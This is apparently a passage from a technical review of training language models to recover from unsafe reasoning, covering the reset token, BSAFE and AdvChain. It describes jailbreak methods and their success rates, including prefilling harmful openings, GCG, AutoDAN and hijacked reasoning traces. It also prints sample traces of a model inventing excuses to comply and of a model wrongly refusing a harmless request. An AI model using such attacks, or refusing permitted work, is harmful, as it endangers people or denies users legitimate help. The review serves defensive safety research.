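*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes the same slow drift in a newer system from the company. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur et al., 2025) reports that this car ended up straddling the lane boundary, and uses it as an analogy for reasoning models trained only on correct traces.

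Goff and colleagues addressed this by training the driving model in simulation, where it could make its own mistakes safely. One of their simulators is a generative video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action. It also has to provide the correct action at each moment, and at first it had the same weakness as the driving model, because it too had learned from human driving. The team solved this by giving the simulator information about where the car would be a few moments later, which let it work out a path back when, for example, the car had moved half a metre to the left.

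An older simulator shifted and redrew real camera images, leaving visible flaws that grew with the car's distance from its original path. The driving model learned to read its position from these flaws, which do not exist on a real road. Artificial mistakes can therefore teach a model to recognise signs of how they were made. The same risk applies to mistakes inserted into reasoning traces, and Wu and colleagues found that training on inserted errors did little to improve models' ability to correct their own.

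### Compounding errors are not inevitable

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how large the errors would be after training with logarithmic loss, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. They looked at the chance $\rho$ that the copy's actions depart from the expert's at any point in a sequence. If the total reward at stake is $R$, the copy loses at most $R\rho$, even if it never recovers from a departure.

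For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that after $n$ demonstrations

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies it could have learned. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If only the outcome earns a reward, $R = 1$ and the length of the task drops out altogether. A safety score for the final answer is closer to this second case.

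The result requires the policy to use the same weights at every step, as language models do. If each step had its own weights, quadratic growth could return. One of the candidate policies must also match the expert exactly. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues showed that no method of querying the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on the guarantee for every set of policies.

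Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with their theory. Models trained to copy a simulated walking figure and an Atari player did not fall further behind their experts as the task got longer. In a test closer to language, however, where a small transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, longer sequences led to larger losses. The researchers attribute this to the expert's task becoming more complex as the sequences get longer.

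This work weakens the claim that errors must grow quickly, but it does not show that copying teaches recovery. The guarantee relies entirely on departures from the demonstrations being rare, so a policy that never recovers from one could still satisfy it.

Safety training also only loosely meets the theorem's conditions. The traces in datasets such as STAR-1 are sampled from a model that could have written something different each time. Foster and colleagues proved that when an expert acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. The theorem also assumes that tasks in use come from the same source as tasks in training, but people write jailbreaks specifically to differ from what a model has seen.

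Foster and colleagues also give an example in which learning to correct mistakes is far easier than learning to avoid them. The expert's behaviour at the first of two steps is very complicated, but correcting a mistake at the second step is simple. A learner limited to demonstrations needs more of them as the first step becomes more complex, while one that can query the expert after its own mistakes needs only a few attempts. They call the example somewhat contrived, but safety may have a similar structure, because a harmful request can be disguised in many ways while the right response after noticing one is often a plain refusal.

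### When errors cluster

The two-state model treats every step of every trace alike, but real errors cluster. Wu and colleagues found that a model's errors depend on the context, and that a model often repeats a mistake right after pointing it out.

Clustering the risk in some prompts can make results better or worse. Suppose that a tenth of prompts carry all the risk, with a 20% chance of leaving the safe path at each step. The average chance at the first step is still 2%, but only about 10% of 50-step traces end off the path if none return, compared with 64% when the risk is spread evenly.

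Suppose instead that every prompt carries the same 2% risk, but that wrong turns come in two equally common kinds. The model has a 60% chance per step of reversing one kind and never reverses the other. The average chance of returning immediately after a wrong turn is still 30%, yet about 40% of the traces are off the path after 50 steps, compared with 6% in the simple model. An average recovery rate can therefore look reassuring even when most failures come from a few kinds of error that the model rarely or never reverses.

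### Models that correct users but not themselves

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a model has learned nothing it can use after a mistake. Models learn from text before safety training, and some of that text contains corrections. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models that can correct an error do so when the error is in their own text.

The method places the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. When a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3, the model points out the mistake and gives 2. When the user only asks the question and the experimenter prefills the model's reply with the statement that the answer is 3, the model ends its reply there. The model can evidently produce the right answer, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why it leaves the error uncorrected.

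Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's text}}.$$

A blind spot of 0% means the position makes no difference, and 100% means the model never corrects itself. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solutions, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test on logic and keeping track of objects, the blind spot averaged 62.8%.

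Tsui gives an explanation similar to Zhu and colleagues', that people who write or rate training examples prefer polished answers, so the examples seldom contain a corrected mistake. To check this, Tsui counted phrases such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several fine-tuning datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the median example had none. In two large sets of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The reasoning dataset used to train s1.1, the model whose excuses Yong and Bach studied, was an exception, with a median of zero.

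Two interventions support the explanation. Tsui fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of these traces were not about mathematics, although most of the benchmark is, so the model apparently learned a general habit of checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the models.

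The table shows how often several models reached the right answer after an error in their own text. Each Qwen3 model has the same weights in both modes, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are separate models.

| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, "Wait" added | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
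| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

So reasoning models often correct themselves before any safety training, at least in mathematics. This makes it less surprising that Yong and Bach's retrained model could refuse after writing an excuse, even though its safety examples contained no corrections.

However, the habit is uneven. On the harder problems, the 8B distilled Llama model corrected errors in its own text almost as often as errors in the user's text. On the trivial questions, it reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's text, but only 46.2% of the time when the error was in its own.

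Inserted errors also differ from the ones models make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or may have failed to use it. Tsui therefore describes the 64.5% figure as a product of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models miss their own errors in practice.

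Unsafe reasoning may be harder to catch than an arithmetic error. A model can check that 1 + 1 is not 3, but if it assumes in its reasoning that the user is a security professional, the prompt may contain nothing to contradict that, so checking may not reveal a mistake.

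## Early recovery training: refusals after a harmful opening, and the reset token

Recovery training began in 2024 with chat models that answer without first writing a reasoning trace. A harmful answer from such a model often opens with a few agreeable words, such as "Sure, here is", and researchers tried to teach models to switch to a refusal after such an opening. Those models are now old, but later work on reasoning traces reused much of their method.

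### Safety training that fades after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

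Those opening words prevent most harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers prefilled its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned that text starting with an apology rarely goes on to comply. A developer could therefore get a good safety score just by making such openings more likely.

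To find out whether safety training does this, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to the instructions. They then compared the chat model with the base model at each position $k$ in these answers, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

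The divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer gave an attack success rate of 42.1%, and prefilling 40 tokens gave 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning does not supply the missing examples. A model that reliably refuses from the first word stops producing harmful openings, so it gets no reward for recovering from one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a further cause, that training updates are weaker at later positions because early tokens influence everything after them. The declining divergence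 fits either explanation.

### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues remedied this by writing the missing examples, each combining a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and attached the refusal with no transition. In their illustration, the answer gives the first step of building a bomb and then switches to "I cannot fulfill your request". They concede that the result is not coherent language, which is also why ordinary training data contain nothing like it.

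The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful opening, without making the opening more probable. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term preserves the model's normal behaviour by training on harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful examples.

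The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters that makes the model start complying when an attacker adds it to the request.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
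| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training made the model slightly less helpful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training protected less completely against GCG, perhaps because GCG leaves a strange string in the prompt and no training example had prepared the model for that.

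Later tests showed that recovery training still helps after long harmful openings, but much less reliably. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used openings of 500 tokens. Gemma 2 9B refused after 47% to 61% of them with recovery training, depending on the dataset, and after at most 1.3% without it. These figures may be somewhat low because the researchers detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases, the method that agreed least with human labels in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

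The skill was also easy to erase. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the model's refusals after 100-token harmful openings from 90% to 10%. Bach and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Llama-2-7B-Chat. After harmless fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of AdvBench requests if it had received recovery training and 21.4% if it hadn't. But that test measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which it may do long after it has lost the ability to recover from a harmful opening.

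Newer models remain vulnerable to prefilling. In Bach and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 23.0% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% against Llama 3.1 8B and 96.1% against Qwen3-8B. Their remedy penalises tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does in harmful contexts. It reduced the success rate against Qwen3-8B to 16.4%, and the number of safe responses that included explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384.

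### The reset token

If a model refuses after writing the first step of a harmful recipe, the user can still read that step. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, addressed this by giving the model a special token that means "reset". When the model writes this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where the researchers think it can help the model write a safer answer.

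They trained the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B because the chat versions already had safety training. Their data came from a public dataset that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They used Llama Guard 2 to keep only the pairs in which the preferred answer $y^+$ was safe and the rejected answer $y^-$ was unsafe. This left 1,367 pairs, which they mixed with 12,260 pairs about ordinary requests. They then tried random openings of each unsafe answer until Llama Guard 2 labelled one unsafe. An opening chosen this way contains unsafe content for the model to react to, but can stop before the end of the answer.

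Supervised fine-tuning minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{reset} \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus \text{prefix}(y^-))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big],$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The loss counts the reset token and the safe answer but not the unsafe opening, the same precaution that Mao and colleagues later took with flawed reasoning.

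After this stage, Llama gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of 1,033 harmful prompts, barely less than the 5.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It gave about 50 unsafe answers but reset on only about two prompts (0.2%). When the researchers prefilled an agreeable opening, the same model reset 66.7% of the time, so it had learned to reset but almost never did so in text it wrote itself.

A second stage used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. There were two kinds of pair:

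| Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Unsafe opening, reset, safe answer | The whole unsafe answer |
| The whole safe answer | Safe opening, reset, unsafe answer |

The two responses in each pair share an opening, so its probability cancels out of the comparison. The model can therefore learn to prefer a reset without learning to prefer the unsafe opening before it.

After DPO, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained with DPO on the same data without resets. Gemma's rate fell to 6.1%, compared with 10.8%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

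Llama now reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts. Since the comparison model answered unsafely only about 5% of the time, many of these resets probably replaced openings that were already safe. In one example, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets and declines again. The training pairs may be responsible, because they penalise a reset that leads to an unsafe answer but not a needless reset between two safe answers. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention that pairs penalising needless resets are possible, but left them out for simplicity.

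On harmful prompts, resetting delayed the first useful text by about a second and cut the output of useful tokens by about 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's score before the models chose each token removed most of both effects and kept a similar level of safety, but lowering it a lot doubled the rate of unsafe answers. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

Resetting also helped against deliberate attacks. It cut the success rate of prefilling against Llama from 85.0% to 2.6%, and that of an attack built to suppress the reset token from 73.0% to 21.0%. The most effective attack was AutoDAN, which evolves long prompts from handwritten jailbreaks. It still succeeded 37.0% of the time, although the model reset in 84.5% of its responses. At least 21.5% of the responses must therefore have been harmful even after a reset, which discards the answer but leaves the jailbreak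 in the prompt.

### Going back only to the faulty passage

Starting again makes sense when the answer should have been a refusal, but it is wasteful when a model has written pages of good code with one offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for smaller corrections. Its model writes a backtrack token, repeats the faulty passage word for word, writes a replace token and a safer version, and continues. Each safety policy can have its own tokens, so an operator serving medical researchers, for instance, could make corrections of medical content rarer without affecting corrections under other policies.

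Gemma 2 27B generated the 128,000 training examples, in which an answer starts normally, becomes harmful and is then corrected. Some faults are slight. In one example, an answer about leadership refers to a good leader as "he", and the correction changes this to "they". The training loss excludes the faulty passage the first time it appears but includes it when it is repeated, so the model is still trained to write harmful text, but only after a backtrack token.

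Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE by having the model continue 100 answers that begin helpfully and then turn toxic. Gemma 2 9B produced harmful text in 52% of cases before the training and 9% after it, while a "reset" version of the model did so in 45%. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the test answers resemble BSAFE's training data, and because the paper credits the reset method to Qi and colleagues, who trained models to refuse without discarding any text.

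*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that BSAFE's data had made the model's ordinary answers worse. A judge model preferred a standard model's answers 71.8% of the time, a decline that BSAFE's mathematics tests had not revealed. The new method inserts a harmful passage into a good answer written by the model itself, so the right continuation is already known. This brought answer quality back to about even. The model also now names the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove, instead of repeating the bad passage. The software then deletes those tokens from the user's view but keeps them in the model's context.

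After supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 such examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which a critic model scores its own attempts:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Backtracks from a real violation and continues well | +1.0 |
| Backtracks from a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracks when there was no violation | −0.5 |
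| Leaves a violation in place | −1.0 |

These rewards discourage the needless corrections that the reset models made. If a correction always succeeds and the rest of the answer is safe, backtracking increases the expected reward only when the chance of a real violation is above about 43%. However, a violation followed by a good correction gets the same reward as a clean answer, so the reward does not directly discourage the initial violation.

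Fine-tuning on supplied mistakes helped the model recover from such mistakes much more than from its own. When the researchers placed harmful text in the middle of an answer, fine-tuning alone cut Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 81% to 5%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 3%. On plain harmful requests, where any mistake was the model's own, fine-tuning cut the rate only from 27% to 16%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 1%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues' models had shown a similar gap until a further stage of training with DPO.

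Most of the improvement on plain requests seems to come from correcting mistakes rather than avoiding them. In a separate test, blocking the backtrack tokens raised the trained model's attack success rate from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original chat model. The critic did not have to be very accurate, since the attack success rate was still only 2% to 4% with one that was right 82% of the time.

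The figures for other attacks are harder to interpret because the baseline and the trained model may not be the same model. Sel and colleagues report that GCG succeeds less than 5% of the time against their method. But their four baseline scores for GCG and altered sampling settings are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Sel and colleagues otherwise describe experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

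### Interrupting a model without retraining it

Chat models read a special marker at the start of each of their turns, and safety training mostly teaches them to refuse just after it, so Any-Depth Alignment inserts the marker again in the middle of an answer. In one version, the software copies the model's state every 100 tokens, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the copy write up to 20 tokens. If the copy refuses, the software shows that refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise it drops the copy and the answer continues. After 500-token harmful openings, Gemma 2 9B refused 79% to 94% of the time, more often than with recovery training, without any change to its weights.

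A faster version skips generating the extra text and applies a linear classifier to the model's activations at the inserted marker. It caught at least 99.7% of the same openings. It also worked on the 7B distilled model, which often failed to refuse when given the marker. This agrees with Yong and Bach's evidence that a model's internal activations can indicate harm even when the model complies. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, whereas a separate guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to process a 10,000-token answer.

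The classifier raised false alarms on only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. But Gemma refused 14.0% of them without the classifier, and a method that only adds refusals cannot reduce that number. Both versions end the answer instead of repairing it, and some harmful text may reach the user before a check runs.

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes a similar method that does go back and revise. Every 32 tokens, the software prompts the model to classify its text so far as harmless or harmful, then compares the probabilities of those two words. The paper reports that this reduced the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 77.5% to 5.9% but required extra computation.

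### Discarding bad text or arguing against it

A reset token lets the operator's software discard a harmful fragment before the user sees it, whereas a model trained on safety recovery examples leaves the fragment in the answer. The fragment can matter even when a refusal follows, and BSAFE's judge model had instructions to count any harmful information as a failure. However, anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read the text before the reset, and a service that displays text as the model writes it has to hold some back in case a reset follows.

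The reset token and the backtrack command both remove text from the user's view but leave it in the context, so it still influences the model. Software could delete it from the context too, but the model would then be working from the same prompt with no record of what went wrong, and might well make the same mistake again.

Arguing against the bad text leaves a record of what was wrong with it. Suppose a model assumes in its reasoning that the user is a security professional, then writes that nothing in the request supports this. Later steps can build on that conclusion, whereas a bare reset token indicates only that something was wrong. A written correction also needs no special software, and a person reading the trace can check whether it makes sense. However, the original excuse stays in the context and the model may return to it, as in the trace where Yong and Bach found ethical objections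 alternating with excuses.

In a reasoning model, the trace is separate from the answer, so an operator can hide a bad step without a special token. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, nevertheless train reasoning models to use one. Their token starts a period of self-reflection during generation, which lets the model recover after harmful output. It reduced harmful responses from 13.8% to 4.1% on their measure and improved safety under an attack designed against it. A dedicated token is easy to count, and an operator could make it more or less likely, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues did with theirs. Correction examples like AdvChain's instead put both the mistake and its correction into the reasoning trace.

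## Writing a mistake and its correction into the training text: AdvChain

AdvChain is a method for making correction examples, in which a reasoning trace contains a mistake and a later passage corrects it. Zhu and colleagues posted it as a preprint in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Both versions have the same abstract, and the results below come from the preprint.

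AdvChain trains models by supervised fine-tuning, and only the text of the training examples is new. There are two kinds of example. In a temptation-correction example, the user makes a harmful request, the reasoning drifts towards helping, and a correction leads to a refusal. In a hesitation-correction example, the request is harmless, the reasoning drifts towards refusing, and a correction leads to a helpful answer.

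### Building an example

A temptation-correction example takes four steps:

1. Start with a harmful request and a sound reasoning trace, $c_1, \dots, c_n$, that ends in a refusal.
2. Have a stronger "teacher" model pick a point $k$ where a wrong turn would be plausible. There it inserts a passage, $c_{\text{temp}}$, that starts to justify the request and explore how to answer it.
3. Have the teacher write a second passage, $c_{\text{corr}}$, that names the danger in the first, rejects its justification and steers back towards refusing.
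4. Attach the rest of the original trace and smooth the wording.

The finished trace, $c_{\text{adv}}$, therefore consists of the original steps up to the chosen point ($c_{1:k}$), the mistake, the correction and the remaining original steps ($c_{k+1:n}$). The final answer is still a refusal. A hesitation-correction example starts from a helpful trace for a harmless request. The inserted mistake is a wrong conclusion that the request is dangerous and should be refused, and the correction identifies this as a false alarm.

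For the first step, Zhu and colleagues reused existing traces. The harmful requests came from STAR-1, and the harmless ones from the 915 that Wang and colleagues had added to reduce over-refusal. GPT-4o had written those 915 by turning STAR-1's harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure. The final dataset has 800 temptation-correction examples and 200 hesitation-correction examples.

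Zhu and colleagues describe the flawed steps as "internally generated", but the teacher writes them, so they are not on-policy errors. Each correction also comes straight after the mistake, and the remaining steps come from a trace that had no mistakes. A model trained on these examples therefore gets no practice in abandoning a long plan whose later steps all depend on an early error.

To check the data, the researchers had a language model score each step for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The scores for STAR-1's traces stayed low throughout. Those for the temptation-correction traces started low, rose to a peak and then fell, as intended.

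### An example of each kind

In this invented temptation-correction example, the user asks how to read a neighbour's email without the neighbour finding out.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Original opening | The user wants to get into someone else's email account in secret. That would invade the neighbour's privacy, and it is illegal in most places. |
| Inserted mistake | But perhaps the neighbour is ill and the user is trying to help. In that case I could explain how people usually get into an account, as long as I add a warning. |
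| Inserted correction | Wait. The request doesn't mention an illness. I made that up to justify helping. The user also wants to hide this from the neighbour, and a warning wouldn't protect anyone. |
| Original ending | I should decline and suggest contacting the neighbour directly. |
| Answer | I can't help you get into someone else's email. If you're worried about your neighbour, you could knock on the door or call a relative. |

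The inserted mistake combines the two most common errors that Mao and colleagues found in models' own traces: inventing an innocent purpose and trusting a disclaimer to make the answer acceptable.

In the hesitation-correction example, the user asks how to kill a Python process.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Original opening | The user has a Python program running and wants to stop it. I should explain how to find its process ID. |
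| Inserted mistake | However, the user is asking how to kill something. Instructions for killing could lead to violence, so I should refuse. |
| Inserted correction | No, that's a misreading. In computing, killing a process means stopping a program. Nobody could get hurt, and a refusal would leave the user stuck. |
| Original ending | On Linux or a Mac, the user can look up the ID and then pass it to the kill command. |
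| Answer | Run `pgrep -l python` to find the process ID, then `kill` followed by that number. If the program doesn't stop, try `kill -9` and the number. |

The hesitation is easy to check because the word "process" makes the user's meaning clear. The temptation is harder to check because nothing in the request proves that the neighbour is well. The correction therefore has to point out that the excuse is unsupported and would not justify the answer even if it were true.

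Both examples end where the original trace was already heading before the insertion, and every other example in the dataset is built the same way. A model might therefore learn to return to its first inclination after any doubt, without weighing the request again. That habit would work when its first reading is right but fail when a jailbreak looks innocent at first. Starting the model from traces that are wrong from the first sentence could reveal the habit, but none of Zhu and colleagues' tests does this.

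### Training on the mistake itself

For each request $x$, trace $c_{\text{adv}}$ and answer $a$, training maximises the probability of the whole text:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,\, c_{\text{adv}},\, a)} \log P(c_{\text{adv}}, a \mid x; \theta).$$

This is the usual fine-tuning objective. For a temptation-correction example, the log-probability splits into four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\log P(c_{1:k} \mid x) + \log P(c_{\text{temp}} \mid x, c_{1:k}) \\
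&+ \log P(c_{\text{corr}} \mid x, c_{1:k}, c_{\text{temp}}) + \log P(c_{k+1:n}, a \mid x, c_{1:k}, c_{\text{temp}}, c_{\text{corr}}).
\end{aligned}$$

The second part teaches the model to write a mistake after a safe opening, and the third teaches it to correct that mistake. Qi and colleagues, Zhang, Chi and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues all left the harmful text out of the loss to avoid teaching the model to write it. When Mao and colleagues included it in the loss, the attack success rate against their model on WildJailbreak nearly tripled.

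The risk is greater when every example contains a mistake, as in AdvChain. A model that matched this data perfectly would make a mistake in every trace. If a model makes a mistake in a share $q$ of its traces and corrects a share $s$ of those, then a share $q(1-s)$ of all traces ends with the mistake uncorrected. Suppose a model originally makes mistakes on 20% of harmful requests and never corrects them. If training makes it err every time, it has to correct more than 80% of its mistakes to fail less often than before, and 95% to fail only 5% of the time.

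Zhu and colleagues do not report whether their trained models make such mistakes unprompted. They scored the steps of the training examples but report no such scores for the traces that the trained models wrote. Their safety results do not show this either, because the guard model judged only the final answer. A low attack success rate could come from a model that rarely makes these mistakes or from one that makes them every time and nearly always corrects them. The difference matters when people can read the trace, since a mistake could contain usable harmful detail before the correction arrives.

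### Results on ordinary prompts

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of five models: the 1.5B and 7B distilled Qwen models and the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models. They give no results for the 0.6B model. They trained each model for five passes through the 1,000 examples in batches of 128, which is only about 40 updates.

The paper compares AdvChain with STAR-1, SafeChain and UnsafeChain, using 1,000 examples from each. It also tests the released RealSafe-R1 models, which were trained on 15,000 traces. The table gives the results for the 7B distilled model. The first six columns show attack success rates and the last two show refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better in every column. SafeUnlearning is a set of jailbreak prompts, and "hijacked" refers to a test in which the model continues from a sabotaged trace.

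| Training | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak, plain requests | SafeUnlearning | WildJailbreak, jailbreaks | Hijacked | XSTest refusals | WildJailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 45.1% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| SafeChain | 38.0% | 38.0% | 24.7% | 39.7% | 24.0% | 44.0% | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| UnsafeChain | 26.0% | 27.0% | 12.7% | 34.9% | 19.3% | 60.7% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
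| STAR-1 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 11.7% | 28.1% | 17.3% | 54.7% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 14.7% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| AdvChain | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

AdvChain did better than the other 1,000-example datasets in every column. Its results on ordinary harmful prompts were close to RealSafe-R1's, though slightly worse on four of the five sets. The gap was wider for the 1.5B model, where attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time on average against AdvChain and 3.1% against RealSafe-R1.

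The advantage over STAR-1 held across the models when averaged over the five sets of ordinary harmful prompts:

| Model | Before training | STAR-1 | AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 74.0% | 28.1% | 9.0% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 39.2% | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.8% | 25.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |

For Qwen3-4B, AdvChain's advantage over STAR-1 came entirely from jailbreaks. On SafeUnlearning's jailbreaks, AdvChain scored 17.4% and STAR-1 scored 37.2% (lower is better). On plain harmful requests, STAR-1 did as well or slightly better, scoring 2.5% on HarmBench compared with AdvChain's 4.0%. Jailbreak prompts often include an excuse for the request, so training a model to reject excuses in its own reasoning may also help it reject excuses from users.

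The learning rate may also explain part of AdvChain's advantage. Zhu and colleagues trained AdvChain with a rate of $10^{-4}$ and the comparison models with each dataset's default settings. For STAR-1, Wang and colleagues give a default rate of $10^{-5}$, with the same batch size and number of passes as AdvChain. If Zhu and colleagues used that default, each update could change AdvChain's weights about ten times as much as STAR-1's.

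Small differences in these tables mean little. Some rows also seem to come from different numbers of prompts. For example, RealSafe-R1's 0.2% on plain WildJailbreak requests could be one answer in 500, but no whole number of answers out of 500 gives STAR-1's 11.67%.

Comparisons with other papers are even less reliable. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, also trained the 7B distilled model on STAR-1. They measured attack success rates of 65.0% on HarmBench and 47.6% on StrongReject, while Zhu and colleagues measured 8.0% on HarmBench and 6.0% on StrongReject. AdvChain's results can be compared with the other rows of its own table, but they cannot be ranked against figures from other papers.

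### Continuing from a hijacked trace

The hijacking test comes closest to measuring recovery. Zhu and colleagues collected 150 harmful requests that the original 7B model had properly refused. A teacher model rewrote the safe trace from each refusal, inserting a "pivot" that shifted the reasoning from refusal towards compliance. The tested model then continued from the altered trace, and Llama Guard 3 judged its final answer.

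The original model gave harmful answers to 112 of the 150 requests it had previously refused. A few of these might have gone wrong on a second attempt anyway, because sampling varies, but the pivot must have caused most of the change. Training on idealised traces gave limited protection, as the STAR-1 model still failed 82 times. The AdvChain model failed 14 times.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that temptation-correction training builds "cognitive immunity" to manipulated reasoning. Their test is well suited to showing such an effect because its prompts have the same structure as the training examples, with a safe opening followed by a passage, written by a teacher model, that argues for helping. The AdvChain model had practised on 800 traces with this structure, and the other models had not. The result therefore shows that the model learned what it practised and could apply it to new requests.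 It is weaker evidence that the model can recover from its own errors or from errors with a different structure. Sel and colleagues' models, for example, learned to recover from supplied mistakes much sooner than from their own.

The attack uses the same altered traces for every model, although Zhu and colleagues call it adaptive. An attacker adapting to AdvChain would look for pivots that a model trained with it fails to correct, perhaps by writing a false correction in favor of helping.

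The results for Qwen3-4B are less striking. The original model failed on 30.0% of the hijacked traces, compared with 12.7% (19 failures) after STAR-1 training and 8.7% (13 failures) after AdvChain training. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, so training on idealised traces worked nearly as well for this model. The hijacked traces began as another model's reasoning, which may have made the pivots less effective.

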